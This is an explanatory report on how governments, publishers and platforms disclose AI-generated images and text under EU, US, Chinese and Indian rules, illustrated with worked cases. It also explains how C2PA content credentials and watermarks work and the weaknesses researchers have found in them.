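Experiments could separate these causes, but none of the main ones tested whether people who catch a government or a newspaper using a fake go on to doubt its next genuine picture, or everyone else's. Vaccari and Chadwick used a film that a website had made to warn the public. The Süddeutsche Zeitung openly showed its readers AI pictures as a puzzle. Schiff and colleagues cropped news banners out of their videos so that participants would react to the politician and not to the outlet.

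Sceptics think the alarm is overstated. *Echoes of Doubt* cites research by Acerbi, Altay and Mercier finding that people encounter misinformation online less often than most of us assume, despite high public concern. Schiff and colleagues review similar arguments that false stories make up a small part of what people read, reach mainly strong partisans, and compete with many other messages. AI may not make false stories more convincing either. In *Trust in Disinformation Narratives*, participants trusted fake articles by AI and by human writers about equally, except that they trusted anti-vaccine articles more when AI had written them.

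These are good reasons to doubt that fakes change many minds. They are weaker reasons to dismiss the liar's dividend, because a politician who calls a scandal fake only needs people to know that fakes exist. The sceptics' evidence is also mostly about anonymous or fringe sources. A reader who suspects a stranger's photograph can look for the same event on a government website or in a newspaper. If those publish fakes as well, the reader has no obvious place left to check. Several of the experts Huamani interviewed about the altered picture of Nekima Levy Armstrong's arrest had this kind of worry about official sources, but they were giving their judgement rather than reporting a measured effect.

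Iran gives some idea of what happens when people can't rely on official information. Rigot and Alimardani report that during the attacks of June 2025, many Iranians assumed their government was inventing or exaggerating the death toll until they saw the damage themselves. They also distrusted Israel's evacuation warnings, some of which were vague or inaccurate. AI-generated emergency alerts and faked official messages circulated alongside the real ones, so people had to guess whether a warning meant bombs were coming. Most of this distrust came from decades of official lies, and AI only added to it. The example is therefore better evidence that official credibility can save lives than that synthetic media destroys that credibility.

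## What do laws and professional codes require institutions to disclose?

Since August 2026, European Union law has required organisations that use AI professionally, including governments, to disclose realistic synthetic pictures, video and audio. Articles that an editor has properly checked are exempt. A government that breaks the rule might not face a fine. The United States has no equivalent federal law. Most states have laws on AI in election material, but these often apply only in the weeks before a vote and rarely cover a government's ordinary publicity.

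### Article 50 of the EU AI Act

The EU's disclosure rules are in Article 50 of the AI Act, its 2024 law on AI systems. The amended text, in the European Commission's *Article 50*, divides the duties between providers, which develop AI systems and supply them under their own name, and deployers, which use them professionally. A company that sells an image generator is a provider, and a newspaper that uses it to illustrate an article is a deployer.

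Providers must mark synthetic text, images, audio and video in a machine-readable format so that software can identify them as synthetic. The marking must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, as far as is technically feasible. A newspaper can't treat this hidden mark as its own disclosure. Under the European Commission's guidelines, people must be able to notice a deployer's disclosure without special tools.

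Deployers must disclose deepfakes. Under the Act, these are images, audio or video that AI has generated or manipulated to look or sound like something real, and that someone could wrongly take to be "authentic or truthful". In the Commission's interpretation, the subject only has to be something that could plausibly exist, and the publisher need not have meant to deceive anyone. The Commission also says publishers must consider everyone likely to see the item, including children and older people. A realistic avatar of a chief executive congratulating staff counts as a deepfake, as does a product picture that makes the product look better than it is, but a cheese advert with arguing mice does not.

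The duty is lighter for work that is evidently artistic, creative, satirical or fictional. The publisher still has to disclose the deepfake, but can do it in a way that doesn't spoil the work. The ordinary duty applies if the audience might not realise that an item is satire, or if the item both informs and entertains.

The rule for text is narrower. Deployers must disclose AI-generated or manipulated text only when they publish it to inform the public on matters of public interest, such as politics or health. They are exempt if a person has reviewed the text and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. The reviewer must examine the substance and at least check the facts. The exemption no longer applies if AI makes a substantive change after the editor has approved the text.

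Public bodies can use this exemption too. For example, a weather service has to label an AI-written storm warning unless an official checks and approves it before it is posted.

Article 50 also exempts uses of AI that the law authorises to detect, prevent, investigate or prosecute crime. The authorising law must specify the purposes and circumstances of the use and protect other people's rights, so a police force can't claim the exemption for everything it posts.

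The duties on deployers took effect on 2 August 2026. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) explains that providers had until 2 December to start marking the output of systems already on the market. That grace period has ended, so all of these duties now apply. Deepfakes made before 2 August don't need a label, but AI text written before then does if a deployer publishes it after that date and no exemption applies.

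Companies that break these rules risk fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized companies. National authorities handle most enforcement, and anyone can complain to them. Poland's authority was the first in the EU to be fully set up and began work on 28 October 2026, according to the Chinese technology news site 凤凰网科技 (2026).

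The Act expressly includes public authorities among deployers, so a ministry has to label its deepfakes. EU institutions face fines of up to €750,000, but under Article 99, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XII*, each member state decides how far its own public bodies can be fined, and could choose not to fine them at all.

### What the code of practice asks for

Article 50 doesn't prescribe a particular watermark or label, but the European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* gives more detail. The Commission has judged the code adequate, so signatories can rely on it to show that they comply. Organisations that don't sign have to show regulators that their own methods work.

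The European Commission's code has separate sections for providers and deployers. According to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act* (2026), providers that sign the code must generally combine digitally signed metadata (information stored in the file) with an invisible watermark. They must also offer a way to detect the marks, usually for free. Text in a chat window can't carry metadata, so it needs only a watermark. Text shorter than 200 tokens (words or parts of words) needs no mark.

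Deployers that sign must use an EU icon with the letters "AI" or an equivalent label. In a video, the label must appear at the start, after interruptions and at regular intervals. Audio must begin with a short spoken notice. Ken Paxton's ad against James Talarico, which disclosed its use of AI only after 20 seconds, would not meet this standard.

The European Commission lists 192 signatories to the deployers' section of the code, including Lufthansa, the picture agency Getty Images and the Lithuanian news sites Delfi and 15min. A few are public bodies, such as the National Bank of Romania, the European Court of Auditors and Barcelona's provincial council. The list includes no national ministries and no recognisable political parties. Ministries and parties that have not signed must still follow Article 50, but they have not committed to the code's more specific rules on where and when a label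 appears.

### Disclaimers and bans in American elections

In August 2026, 29 American states had laws in force on AI deepfakes in elections, according to a National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL) count reported in Axios' *Voters face uneven AI deepfake protections* (2026). Courts had permanently blocked such laws in two more states, California and Hawaii. Ballotpedia's *Deepfake policy in the United States* counted 28 states that had passed such laws by early January, so the number had been growing.

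Of the 31 states in the NCSL count, 28 require a disclaimer and three (Maryland, Minnesota and Texas) ban certain deepfakes even when they are labeled, according to Kansas Press Association's *As AI political deepfake advertisements go viral, state lawmakers struggle* (2026). MultiState's *How States Are Regulating AI-Generated Election Content* also counts Oregon as a state with a ban.

Many of the laws apply only close to an election, most often in the last 90 days. Texas's period is 30 days, while Maryland's ban applies all year. A campaign in a state with a 90-day limit could run an unlabelled deepfake in the spring and stop before the law applied, although voters might still remember it in November.

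Louisiana allows certain ads that falsely depict a candidate only if they carry a clear warning. Someone who omits the warning and damages a candidate's reputation or deceives voters faces a fine of up to $2,000, two years in prison or both. Local district attorneys generally decide whether to prosecute. The law doesn't cover candidates for Congress or other federal offices.

Maryland's ban is stricter than Louisiana's labeling law because a label would not make that fake confession legal. But the ban may be harder to enforce. Prosecutors would have to show that the person who spread the confession acted knowingly or recklessly, with an intent such as influencing votes, and that there was actual or intended harm to a voter or a ballot petition. The law doesn't define that harm, and misleading voters about a candidate doesn't automatically count. The maximum penalty is a $5,000 fine, five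 years in prison or both.

These laws cover material about candidates or elections, so they would rarely apply to a government's ordinary publicity. States would also struggle to enforce them against the White House, because the US Constitution limits state power to regulate the federal government.

### Free speech in court

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects political speech especially strongly, and several of these laws have failed in court. In 2024 a federal judge blocked much of a California law against deceptive election deepfakes, finding that it probably restricted too much protected speech, including satire. A year later, Judge John Mendez struck down a second California law, which would have required social media platforms to remove candidate deepfakes that users reported (Bloomberg Government's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* (2025)).

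After the first of these rulings, R Street, a think tank that favours limited government, argued that the bans in Texas and Minnesota were legally vulnerable. Disclaimers looked safer because they let the ad run. But *Federal court blocks Montana's AI campaign ad law* (Lutey, 2026) reported that in September 2026 a federal judge blocked Montana from enforcing its AI law against a political action committee and Dan Bartel, a former Republican legislator who coordinates the committee's advertising. *Judge restricts enforcement of Montana law against AI 'deepfakes' in campaign ads* (Ambarian, 2026) described the law as requiring disclosure.

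The problem with Montana's deepfake law seems to have been which ads needed a disclaimer. MediaPost's *Montana Deepfake Law Likely Unconstitutional, Judge Rules* (2026) reported that the law covered negative ads. Manney's *Montana Wanted to Stop AI Lies* (2026), an opinion piece on a conservative website, says the judge was concerned about viewpoint discrimination, or treating speech differently because of the opinion it expresses. Covering flattering deepfakes too might avoid that objection, but it would regulate more speech.

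Minnesota's stricter law, which is still in force, makes it a crime to knowingly share a deepfake within 90 days of an election with intent to harm a candidate's reputation or influence the result. In February 2026 a federal appeals court refused to suspend the law because a state legislator had waited 16 months to ask (Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026)). A political commentator who joined the challenge had no standing to sue (Moreno's *8th Circ. Lets Stand Minn. Law Banning Election Deepfakes* (2026)). In a separate case, a judge rejected X's claim that a federal law protecting online platforms overrides the ban, but did not rule on free speech (MediaPost's *Judge Narrows Musk's Challenge To Minnesota Deep Fake Law*). None of these decisions shows that the ban is constitutional.

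### The federal gap and New York's rule on adverts

Federal law did not regulate AI imitations in political ads as of June 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026). In 2024, the Federal Election Commission decided not to write a new rule for AI, saying only that an existing ban on fraudulently posing as another candidate or party applies regardless of the technology used. The same year, the Federal Communications Commission proposed requiring on-air disclosure of AI in political ads on television and radio, but has not adopted the rule. Shapanka, in *What State AI Election Laws Mean For The 2026 Midterms*, warns that without federal rules or agreement among the states, campaigns have to work with outdated laws written for other problems.

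Since June 2026, New York has required a conspicuous disclosure in commercial ads that contain a synthetic performer. This means a generated person who looks like a human performer but isn't recognisable as anyone real. Whoever produces or creates the ad must disclose this, but only if they know the performer is synthetic. The civil penalty is $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for each later one, which is very little for a national brand. The law exempts audio ads and ads that use AI only to translate a human performer's words.

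New York's law concerns ads for goods and services, so it wouldn't normally cover a ministry's public health video or a campaign ad. A shampoo company in New York has to disclose that the woman in its ad is synthetic, but a candidate can present the same woman as a satisfied voter without breaking this particular law.

### China and India

China's labelling rules, in force since September 2025, are broader than Europe's. AI services must add visible labels and hidden file marks to many kinds of synthetic text, images, audio and video. Platforms must check for those marks and warn users about suspected synthetic material, and users must declare any synthetic material they post. India's rules took effect in February 2026 and mainly concern platforms and AI tools. Large social networks must ask users whether their uploads are synthetic, check the answers and label the synthetic ones. India dropped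 an earlier proposal that would have required labels to cover at least a tenth of an image.

| Rules | Who has to act | Do they cover a government's own posts? | Who enforces them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **EU, Article 50** | AI providers and professional users | Yes | National authorities, but fines on public bodies depend on the country |
| **US state election laws** | Mostly people who make or distribute election material | Rarely, unless the post concerns an election | Prosecutors, election officials or ethics boards |
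| **New York, synthetic performers** | Makers of ads for goods and services | Not normally | The state, through civil penalties |
| **China** | AI services, platforms and people who post | Apparently, when an agency posts on a platform | The internet regulator, itself part of the state |
| **India** | Mainly AI services and platforms | Indirectly, through the platform | Platforms, under government supervision |

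The last column matters most for governments. China's regulator is unlikely to embarrass the leadership by labelling its propaganda, and an Indian platform might hesitate to challenge a ministry that can penalise it. European authorities should be more independent, but they have not yet shown that they will act against their own governments.

### Codes that go further than the law

Professional codes can cover uses that the law permits. In its 2023 standards, the Associated Press told staff not to use generative AI to create publishable content or to add or remove elements in photographs. The same year, the press freedom group Reporters Without Borders launched the Paris Charter on AI and Journalism, under which journalists may use AI but outlets should disclose any use that significantly affects how they produce or distribute journalism.

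The Associated Press standards exclude synthetic pictures, which protects even readers who wouldn't notice a label. Under the Paris Charter, a newsroom may draft an article with AI but should tell readers, even if an editor has checked the draft. Article 50 of the EU AI Act doesn't require newsrooms to exclude synthetic pictures or to disclose AI-drafted text that an editor has properly checked. Business Insider's policy, which lets staff draft stories with AI and doesn't promise to tell readers, would therefore be compatible with EU law for such text.

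Some governments have set limits for their own staff too. Britain's Government Communication Service has a policy against using generative AI to mislead people or replace the original meaning of existing material. A press officer who added tears to an arrest photograph would break it. But a code like this depends on the government disciplining its own staff, so it is least useful when ministers want the misleading picture.

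Google has required election advertisers to disclose realistic synthetic content since November 2023, and Meta has had a similar rule for political ads since January 2024. Both rules cover realistic events that never happened as well as imitations of real people, so they are broader than many state laws. Both rely heavily on advertisers to declare their own AI use. Platform rules for commercial ads are looser and more varied. TikTok asks advertisers to label realistic AI content, while Meta labels some ads made with its own generative tools.

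Platform ad rules don't cover television, where American stations can't censor a candidate's own ads. They also don't cover unpaid posts, such as the one in which the White House published the altered picture of Nekima Levy Armstrong.

### An altered arrest photograph

If an interior ministry in the EU altered an arrest photograph today to make the suspect cry, as the White House did, it would have to label the image. The picture shows a real person and looks authentic, and the change affects what viewers believe happened. Calling it a meme wouldn't exempt it, because people could easily take it for a real photograph, and a post announcing an arrest is informative. The crime exemption would apply only if a law authorised the alteration for an investigation or prosecution, and making a suspect look weak on social media serves neither purpose.

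The White House's picture needs no EU label because it dates from January 2026. A similar one made now could fall under the Act, since the Commission's guidelines cover foreign deployers who post deepfakes on the open internet and foresee that people in the EU will see them. However, a European regulator seems unlikely to collect a fine from the White House.

American law requires less disclosure. The picture wasn't an election ad or a product ad, so the rules for those ads don't apply. The federal ban on covert propaganda covers material that hides its government source, but the White House posted the picture under its own name. The press photographers' code forbids such alterations but doesn't bind the president's staff. The court rules on prejudicing jurors may be more useful, but they protect a defendant's trial and don't require anyone to tell the public that a picture is false.

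### An AI-drafted article that an editor checks

In the EU, a newspaper can publish an AI-drafted report on a council meeting without a label if an editor checks its substance, including the facts, and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. The newspaper should also make it easy to find out who is responsible. It loses this exemption if the editor only corrects the grammar or lets an AI tool rewrite the approved text.

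The exemption covers only the text. If the newspaper illustrates the report with a realistic generated picture of the meeting, it has to label the picture, however carefully the editor checked it. This distinction makes sense because an editor can check a written claim against the council's minutes, but a generated photograph of the meeting is false evidence even if the article is accurate.

The American election and advertising laws would not require a label on the article, and state election laws typically exempt news organisations. An outlet's own policy might still require it to disclose its AI use. The Associated Press's 2023 standards would not allow the AI draft to be published.

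### A generated crowd in a campaign ad

A picture of a candidate speaking to 50 people would almost certainly become a deepfake under EU law if AI were used to add thousands more to the crowd. The Commission treats some background changes, such as removing a passer-by, as too minor to count, but the size of the crowd is central to what this picture conveys. The campaign would have to label the picture if it controlled how AI was used. If an advertising agency alone controlled that, the agency would have to label it.

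Several American laws probably wouldn't cover a campaign ad that adds an AI-generated crowd to a candidate's real speech. Minnesota's ban covers unauthorised deepfakes of candidates, and this candidate approved the ad. Louisiana requires a disclaimer on ads that falsely depict candidates, so coverage might depend on whether adding the crowd counts as a false depiction. Montana's law was about negative ads. A separate California law, described in WashU Law's *Political Media*, fits this case better. It requires political committees to state "Ad generated or substantially altered using artificial intelligence." Google and Meta would also require disclosure if the crowd looked real.

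Many state laws focus on stopping people from fabricating an opponent's statements, but a campaign can also mislead voters about its own popularity without imitating anyone.

### Should labels be broad or narrow?

Supporters of broad labelling want publishers to disclose nearly every use of AI. Such a rule is easy to understand and doesn't let publishers skip the label by deciding that their own pictures are harmless. Narrow rules require disclosure only when the material could mislead people, so a generated picture of a handshake need not carry the same notice as a fake confession.

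The evidence on trust supports part of the objection to broad labels. Readers often trust accurate work less when it has an AI label, and many seem to assume that no person checked it. If every spelling correction and colour adjustment also had a label, people would learn very little from labels and might stop noticing them. Kuckuk (2025), of the NCSL, told Vermont legislators that research had not clearly shown that disclosure labels work and that a label may hurt the campaign that uses it. If so, a broad rule would put honest campaigns that label harmless pictures at a disadvantage to dishonest ones that ignore the rule.

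But narrow rules let publishers make the first decision about whether their own content needs disclosure, and they have the most reason to get it wrong. The White House called its altered photograph a meme, and a campaign could call its generated crowd a background detail. Even well-meaning publishers may struggle to decide. *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained* (Garina, 2026) points out that the line between a deepfake and ordinary editing still depends on the individual case, as do the scope of the artistic exception and the right form of disclosure.

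The EU's deepfake rule is a reasonable compromise. It leaves out most harmless edits, but the test is whether an item would appear authentic, regardless of whether the publisher thinks it is misleading or intended to deceive anyone. A regulator can overrule the publisher's judgement. The code also encourages labels that let viewers find out whether AI generated the whole item or only modified it, which could reduce the loss of trust over small changes if viewers check.

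This compromise works only if regulators are willing to use that power. If they don't enforce a narrow rule, publishers decide for themselves what is misleading. Most of the AI-generated ads researchers found in the American midterms had no disclaimer, though the law may not have required one for many of them.

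## How do provenance standards work, and where do they break?

Provenance standards attach a record of a file's origin and any changes to the file itself. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group whose members include Adobe, Microsoft, Google, Sony and the Associated Press. Its records, called Content Credentials, are meant to show who signed a file and whether anyone has changed it since. But social media platforms often delete these records, some cameras have signed AI-generated pictures as if they were photographs, and a valid record can accompany a misleading picture.

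### One photograph, from camera to reader

Suppose a news photographer takes a picture of a collapsed bridge with a camera that supports C2PA's technical specification, *Content Credentials*. The camera first writes a set of assertions, which are statements about the picture, such as which camera took it. The assertions can include a thumbnail.

The camera also computes a hash, a short code that a formula produces from the picture's data. The same data always produces the same hash, but changing a single pixel produces a completely different one. Making a second picture with the same hash is practically impossible, so the hash identifies that exact version.

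Next, the camera lists the assertions, including the one that contains the hash, in a document called a claim, and signs the claim digitally. To do this, it computes a signature from the claim using a private key, a secret code that has a matching public key. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature fits the claim, but nobody can produce a valid signature without the private key. The camera also includes a certificate, in which another organisation confirms whose public key it is. The assertions, claim and signature form a manifest, which the camera stores in the picture file.

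An editor at the newspaper crops out some empty road and brightens the picture. These edits change the pixels, so they no longer match the camera's hash. Editing software that supports C2PA therefore adds a second manifest, which lists both edits, contains a hash of the new version and refers to the camera's manifest. The software signs the new manifest with its own certificate and leaves the camera's manifest in the file.

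A reader can then open the published picture in a tool called a validator, which recomputes the hash and compares it with the one in the newest manifest. If they match, nobody has changed the picture since the software signed it. The validator also checks the signature with the public key, and this check would fail if someone had rewritten the record.

Finally, the validator checks whether the certificate came from an issuer it accepts, using a list called a trust list. Without this check, a forger could issue their own certificate in the newspaper's name. C2PA manages a trust list for cameras and software. *Privacy for C2PA signers* (Paquin, 2026) notes that the news standards body IPTC has created a list of verified news publishers.

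The validator can compare the reader's copy only with the newest manifest, because the camera's hash was computed from a version that the newspaper didn't publish. To see what the editor cropped out, a reader has to rely on the software's list of edits and the camera's thumbnail, if there is one.

An AI image generator follows the same steps, except that its record includes an assertion that AI made the picture. C2PA's *Use of Content Credentials to Identify Synthetic and Non Synthetic Content* (2026) also describes how to mark the regions that AI has modified, so a record could show that AI changed the sky but not the bridge. The company that runs the generator can add and sign these assertions automatically, so they don't depend on the user's honesty. For The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025), reporters made a video with OpenAI's generator Sora and found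 the phrases "Created using Generative AI" and "Issued by OpenAI" in the video's record.

### What a valid credential proves

*Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026), a Microsoft study, says a valid credential guarantees that the person or organisation it names signed it and that nobody has tampered with the content or the assertions since. It doesn't show that the content is true. C2PA chose this limit because its principles rule out judging whether a provenance record is "good" or "bad". A validator checks only that the record belongs to the file, has the correct form and hasn't been tampered with.

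The table applies these rules to the bridge photograph.

| What happens | What the validator reports |
|---|---|
| **The newspaper publishes the picture and nobody changes it** | Valid |
| **Someone paints in a burning car and leaves the record in place** | Invalid, because the hash no longer matches |
| **Someone takes a screenshot and posts that** | No record |
| **Someone posts the original file with a caption falsely blaming saboteurs** | Valid |
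| **The photographer took a picture of a screen showing a generated bridge** | Valid, unless the camera detected the screen |
| **A forger signs a generated bridge with a stolen camera key** | Valid, unless the validator learns of the theft |

Provenance checks don't catch a false caption in a social media post because the caption is outside the signed file. The credential could even make the caption more believable, since an experiment by Trattner and colleagues found that provenance labels increased trust.

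The word "authenticity" in C2PA's name is confusing because most people would call a photograph authentic if it showed what really happened. The specification uses the word for facts about a file that a computer can check for tampering. In *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026) complain that C2PA's supporters have sometimes overstated what it can do in promotional material and public statements.

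A missing credential doesn't show whether a picture is real or fake. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a manifest as evidence of provenance when present and "silent when absent". Most genuine photographs have never had a credential, so a reader who distrusted every picture without one would distrust far more real pictures than fakes.

### Why companies add watermarks as well

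A watermark is a signal hidden in the content. Google's SynthID, for example, alters a picture's pixels in ways that people can't see but a matching detector can recognise. Because a watermark is part of the content, it can survive some changes, such as compression or a screenshot, that would remove an attached record.

A watermark holds much less information than a signed record, perhaps only a marker for AI-generated content or a reference to a fuller record stored elsewhere. Detecting a watermark also gives a probability, rather than the definite valid or invalid result of checking a signature. Companies often keep their methods private to make watermarks harder to remove or forge, but *Media Integrity and Authentication* points out that this makes it harder for the public to check a picture themselves.

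Companies pair watermarks with manifests so that the watermark can help recover a lost manifest. Suppose a platform deletes the manifest from the bridge photograph. If the newspaper had added a watermark and stored a copy of the manifest in a searchable repository, a reader's software could use the watermark to find that copy. But the platform has probably compressed the picture too, so its hash no longer matches the one in the manifest, and the software has to rely on the watermark to link them.

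That connection is weaker than a hash. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) describes attacks in which someone makes a picture that the software matches to another picture's legitimate record. The record and the watermark can also contradict each other. For example, an AI-generated picture might keep its watermark but carry a validly signed record that doesn't mention AI. A validator that checked only the signature would miss the contradiction.

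Watermarks sometimes work well, but the result depends on using the right detector. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, removed the visible marks from five pictures made with Google's image generator, and Google's Gemini chatbot still recognised all five as AI-generated. In tests reported by The Decoder, ChatGPT failed to recognise 92 per cent of Sora videos, although OpenAI makes both products. OpenAI had an internal detector for Sora's hidden watermark but did not claim that ChatGPT could recognise the videos.

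In August 2026, Indicator, a publication about online deception, looked for detectors from 13 AI companies. It found only six and fooled five of them.

### What Google's detector found in the arrest photograph

The Intercept used SynthID, Google's detector, to examine the White House's altered photograph of Nekima Levy Armstrong's arrest. The detector first indicated that the picture had been altered with Google's AI tools. After The Intercept published its article, further tests at Google's request gave inconsistent results, including one that classified the picture as authentic. Google said it was looking into why the results differed, but did not explain the difference despite repeated questions from reporters. Two days after publication, The Intercept updated the article and its headline to reflect the uncertainty.

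The "authentic" result was wrong, because the picture clearly differed from Kristi Noem's original. A watermark detector also can't show that a picture is authentic. When SynthID finds no watermark, the picture might still come from another company's generator or from ordinary editing software, or someone might have damaged the watermark.

The first result may well have been correct, although other companies' tools can also make this kind of edit. The later tests may have used different copies of the picture, or the signal may have been too weak to read reliably. Outsiders cannot know what happened without an explanation from Google.

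Noem's original was much better evidence of the alteration than any of these readings. If her picture had included Content Credentials, people could also have checked who signed it and whether anyone had changed it since. But the White House could still have posted its own version without them, and most viewers would have had no reason to look for them.

### Records that disappear before anyone sees them

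Credentials are useful only if they reach the viewer. In October 2025 The Washington Post uploaded its Sora video to eight social media platforms using their default settings, and all eight removed the credentials. Only YouTube gave notice that the video wasn't real, in a description that viewers had to click to open. The notice called the clip "Altered or synthetic content" and did not mention AI.

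Indicator has run larger tests of a related question, whether platforms label AI-generated content. A platform can label content without keeping its credentials, by reading them during upload, adding its own label and then deleting them. In October 2025, Indicator found that five platforms had labelled only 169 of its 516 AI posts, about a third.

For a second audit in March 2026, Indicator made more than 200 images and videos with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI, and did not try to hide their origin. LinkedIn and Pinterest did best, labelling 67 per cent of the content posted there. YouTube labelled about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images and was the only platform that had not improved since October.

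Some of these failures began with the image generator. LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube correctly labelled everything made with OpenAI's tools, according to the IPTC. But Meta's generator used a different metadata tag. Instagram recognised it on some images that LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube missed. Meta is on C2PA's steering committee, yet its generator did not seem to add Content Credentials. Brendan Quinn, the IPTC's managing director, told Indicator that platforms have the talent to implement the standard and "simply need the will to prioritize it".

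These tests used AI-generated content, so they don't directly show what happens to the record of a genuine news photograph. But in *C2PA Investigations*, Bray (2025) reports great difficulty finding a photograph online that had been through only ordinary commercial products and still had its credentials. He blames both social media and professional publishing software, which routinely delete metadata. A newspaper's own website could therefore remove the credentials that its C2PA cameras attach.

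Platforms have a good reason to delete some metadata, because a photograph's metadata can include the location of someone's home. Bray thinks deletion is arguably a sensible default on social media. To keep credentials while protecting privacy, platforms would have to separate the useful parts of a record from the dangerous ones.

Users can also remove credentials accidentally. The Decoder found that Sora's download button preserved a video's credentials, but saving the same video from the browser removed them. C2PA acknowledges in its security documentation that the standard does not protect against complete removal. Someone can therefore delete the credentials from an AI picture to pass it off as real, and an honest publisher may lose the proof that its photograph is genuine.

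### Cameras that signed fakes

A more damaging failure occurs when a false record passes validation. In September 2025 Adam Horshack, a contributor to the website Nikon Rumors, got a Nikon Z6 III to sign an AI-generated picture of a pug flying a plane. The picture then passed validation, according to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025). Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed* reported that Nikon paused its credential service and said it would revoke every certificate it had issued.

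Revoking a certificate means announcing that people should no longer trust it, which works only if validators check for the announcement. heise online's *Photo news* reported that other checking sites still accepted Horshack's false pictures. More than six months after Nikon revoked the certificate, Golaszewski and colleagues found that an Adobe tool still reported the signature as valid. Another tool, Verifieddit, reported it as invalid, but neither showed that the certificate had been revoked.

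To protect privacy, C2PA made it optional for validators to check whether a signer's certificate has been revoked. The method it permits is to ask an online service about that certificate, so the service may learn whose work someone is viewing. Golaszewski and colleagues argue that the check should be mandatory, and that downloading a full list of revoked certificates would protect privacy better because the request wouldn't reveal which one was being checked. C2PA's rules forbid validators from using such lists.

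Google's Pixel camera app, which has C2PA's highest current security rating, was affected as well as Nikon's camera. In *C2PA Cameras Do Not Survive Contact With Reality*, Buchanan (2026) got an AI-generated picture validated as an unedited photograph from the app.

Golaszewski and colleagues also found weaknesses that an attacker can exploit with a real photograph. The standard lets a camera leave some metadata unprotected by the hash so that people can later remove sensitive details such as a location, but an attacker can also replace those details. The researchers changed the location in a Pixel 10 Pro photograph, and a validator displayed the false location without a warning. A real photograph of an explosion could therefore seem to come from another city.

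An attacker could replace the timestamp that shows when a picture was signed. The timestamp covers the signature, but nothing in the signed data refers to the timestamp, so a validator can't detect the replacement. That could help someone pass off an old war photograph as a recent one.

Provenance records can also fail when nobody attacks them. The Arizona Secretary of State's office, which runs the state's elections, tried C2PA on its own material. One of its pictures validated in January 2025 but failed a year later, although the file had not changed. A resident who checked it then could easily have concluded that the state had published a fake. C2PA's specification describes a camera's manifest as remaining valid indefinitely and relies on trusted timestamps to show that a certificate was valid at the time of signing. But Golaszewski and colleagues found that some records become unverifiable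 within months, partly because certificates expire.

C2PA's product certification programme relies largely on what companies report about themselves. Golaszewski and colleagues conclude that nobody should yet depend on the standard for high-stakes uses such as journalism or legal evidence. That seems right where a provenance record would be the only evidence, as with an anonymous photograph offered in court. A newspaper takes less risk when it adds credentials to pictures its editors have already checked, as long as it doesn't present a valid record as proof of what happened.

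Some of the problems can be fixed. Version 2.3 of the specification and the Pixel 10 Pro included some of the researchers' suggestions, but version 2.4, published in April 2026, addressed none of their remaining concerns.

### A genuine signature on a misleading picture

Better security would not stop an authorised signer from misleading people. A party could stage a scene and photograph it with a C2PA camera, or a ministry could sign an old picture of a hospital and present it as new. Both signatures would be genuine. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* cites joint guidance from national cybersecurity agencies, which acknowledge that the standard doesn't prevent legitimate signers from making misleading assertions.

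The White House could have signed its altered photograph of Levy Armstrong's arrest. If the editing software had recorded the use of AI and the press office had kept that record, a validator would have shown the alteration. But the office could have removed the record and signed the finished picture as its publisher. The credential would then have proved that the picture came from the White House, which nobody disputed, but would not have shown that her face had been altered.

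A signature still makes it harder for publishers to disown a picture. If a ministry signed a false photograph and then deleted the post, journalists could prove that the ministry had published the photograph.

Photographing a screen is another way to get a genuine signature on a false scene. Sony says its cameras can check that they captured a three-dimensional subject rather than a flat display (*Camera Authenticity Solution*). This check should catch the simplest tricks, but it can't detect a staged event, because actors and props are three-dimensional too.

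A deceiver may not need a signature if viewers look only for the Content Credentials icon. *Media Integrity and Authentication* warns that anyone can paste the icon onto a picture. Viewers can confirm that a provenance record exists only by opening the picture in a tool they trust.

### Who uses the standard in late 2026

C2PA grew out of two projects, one from Adobe and one from the BBC and Microsoft. In October 2023, Leica's M11-P became the first consumer camera to sign its pictures. By August 2026, Sony, Nikon, Canon and Google's Pixel 10 had also adopted the standard, according to PhotoWorkout's *The iPhone Is Getting a ‘This Is Real’ Button in iOS 27*. Adobe builds the standard into its editing software, and several AI image generators attach provenance records to their images.

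Stout reports in *Sony Camera Verify now widely available* that Sony has opened its Camera Verify service to individual photographers, who can use it to share proof that an image came from a camera. As of December 2026, the service covers only still images, so it can't help a broadcaster authenticate a video.

Broadcasters have been among the standard's main supporters. A European Broadcasting Union report (EBU, 2025) describes C2PA as becoming "a cornerstone for verifiable digital provenance" and explains how journalists and fact-checkers could use it. But support for the standard doesn't guarantee that readers will see its provenance records. Google, Meta and TikTok all belonged to C2PA when The Washington Post found that their platforms removed these records. TikTok now uses the standard, yet it labelled only about a third of the AI content in Indicator's March test.

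Apple (2026) announced Reference Image for the iPhone 18 Pro, which it began selling in September. Gregory (2026), in *Will Apple’s ‘Reference Image’ Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?*, explains how the feature works. In a special mode that the user must turn on, the camera's sensor signs the raw data before any software can alter it. If the user later wants proof, Apple's servers check the signature, turn the data into a viewable picture and sign that picture with Apple's own key.

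The user gets an ordinary photograph to edit and a reference image that nobody can alter without invalidating Apple's signature. Viewers can compare the two instead of reading a list of edits. If someone had taken the picture of Levy Armstrong's arrest this way, anyone with the reference image could have seen that she wasn't crying.

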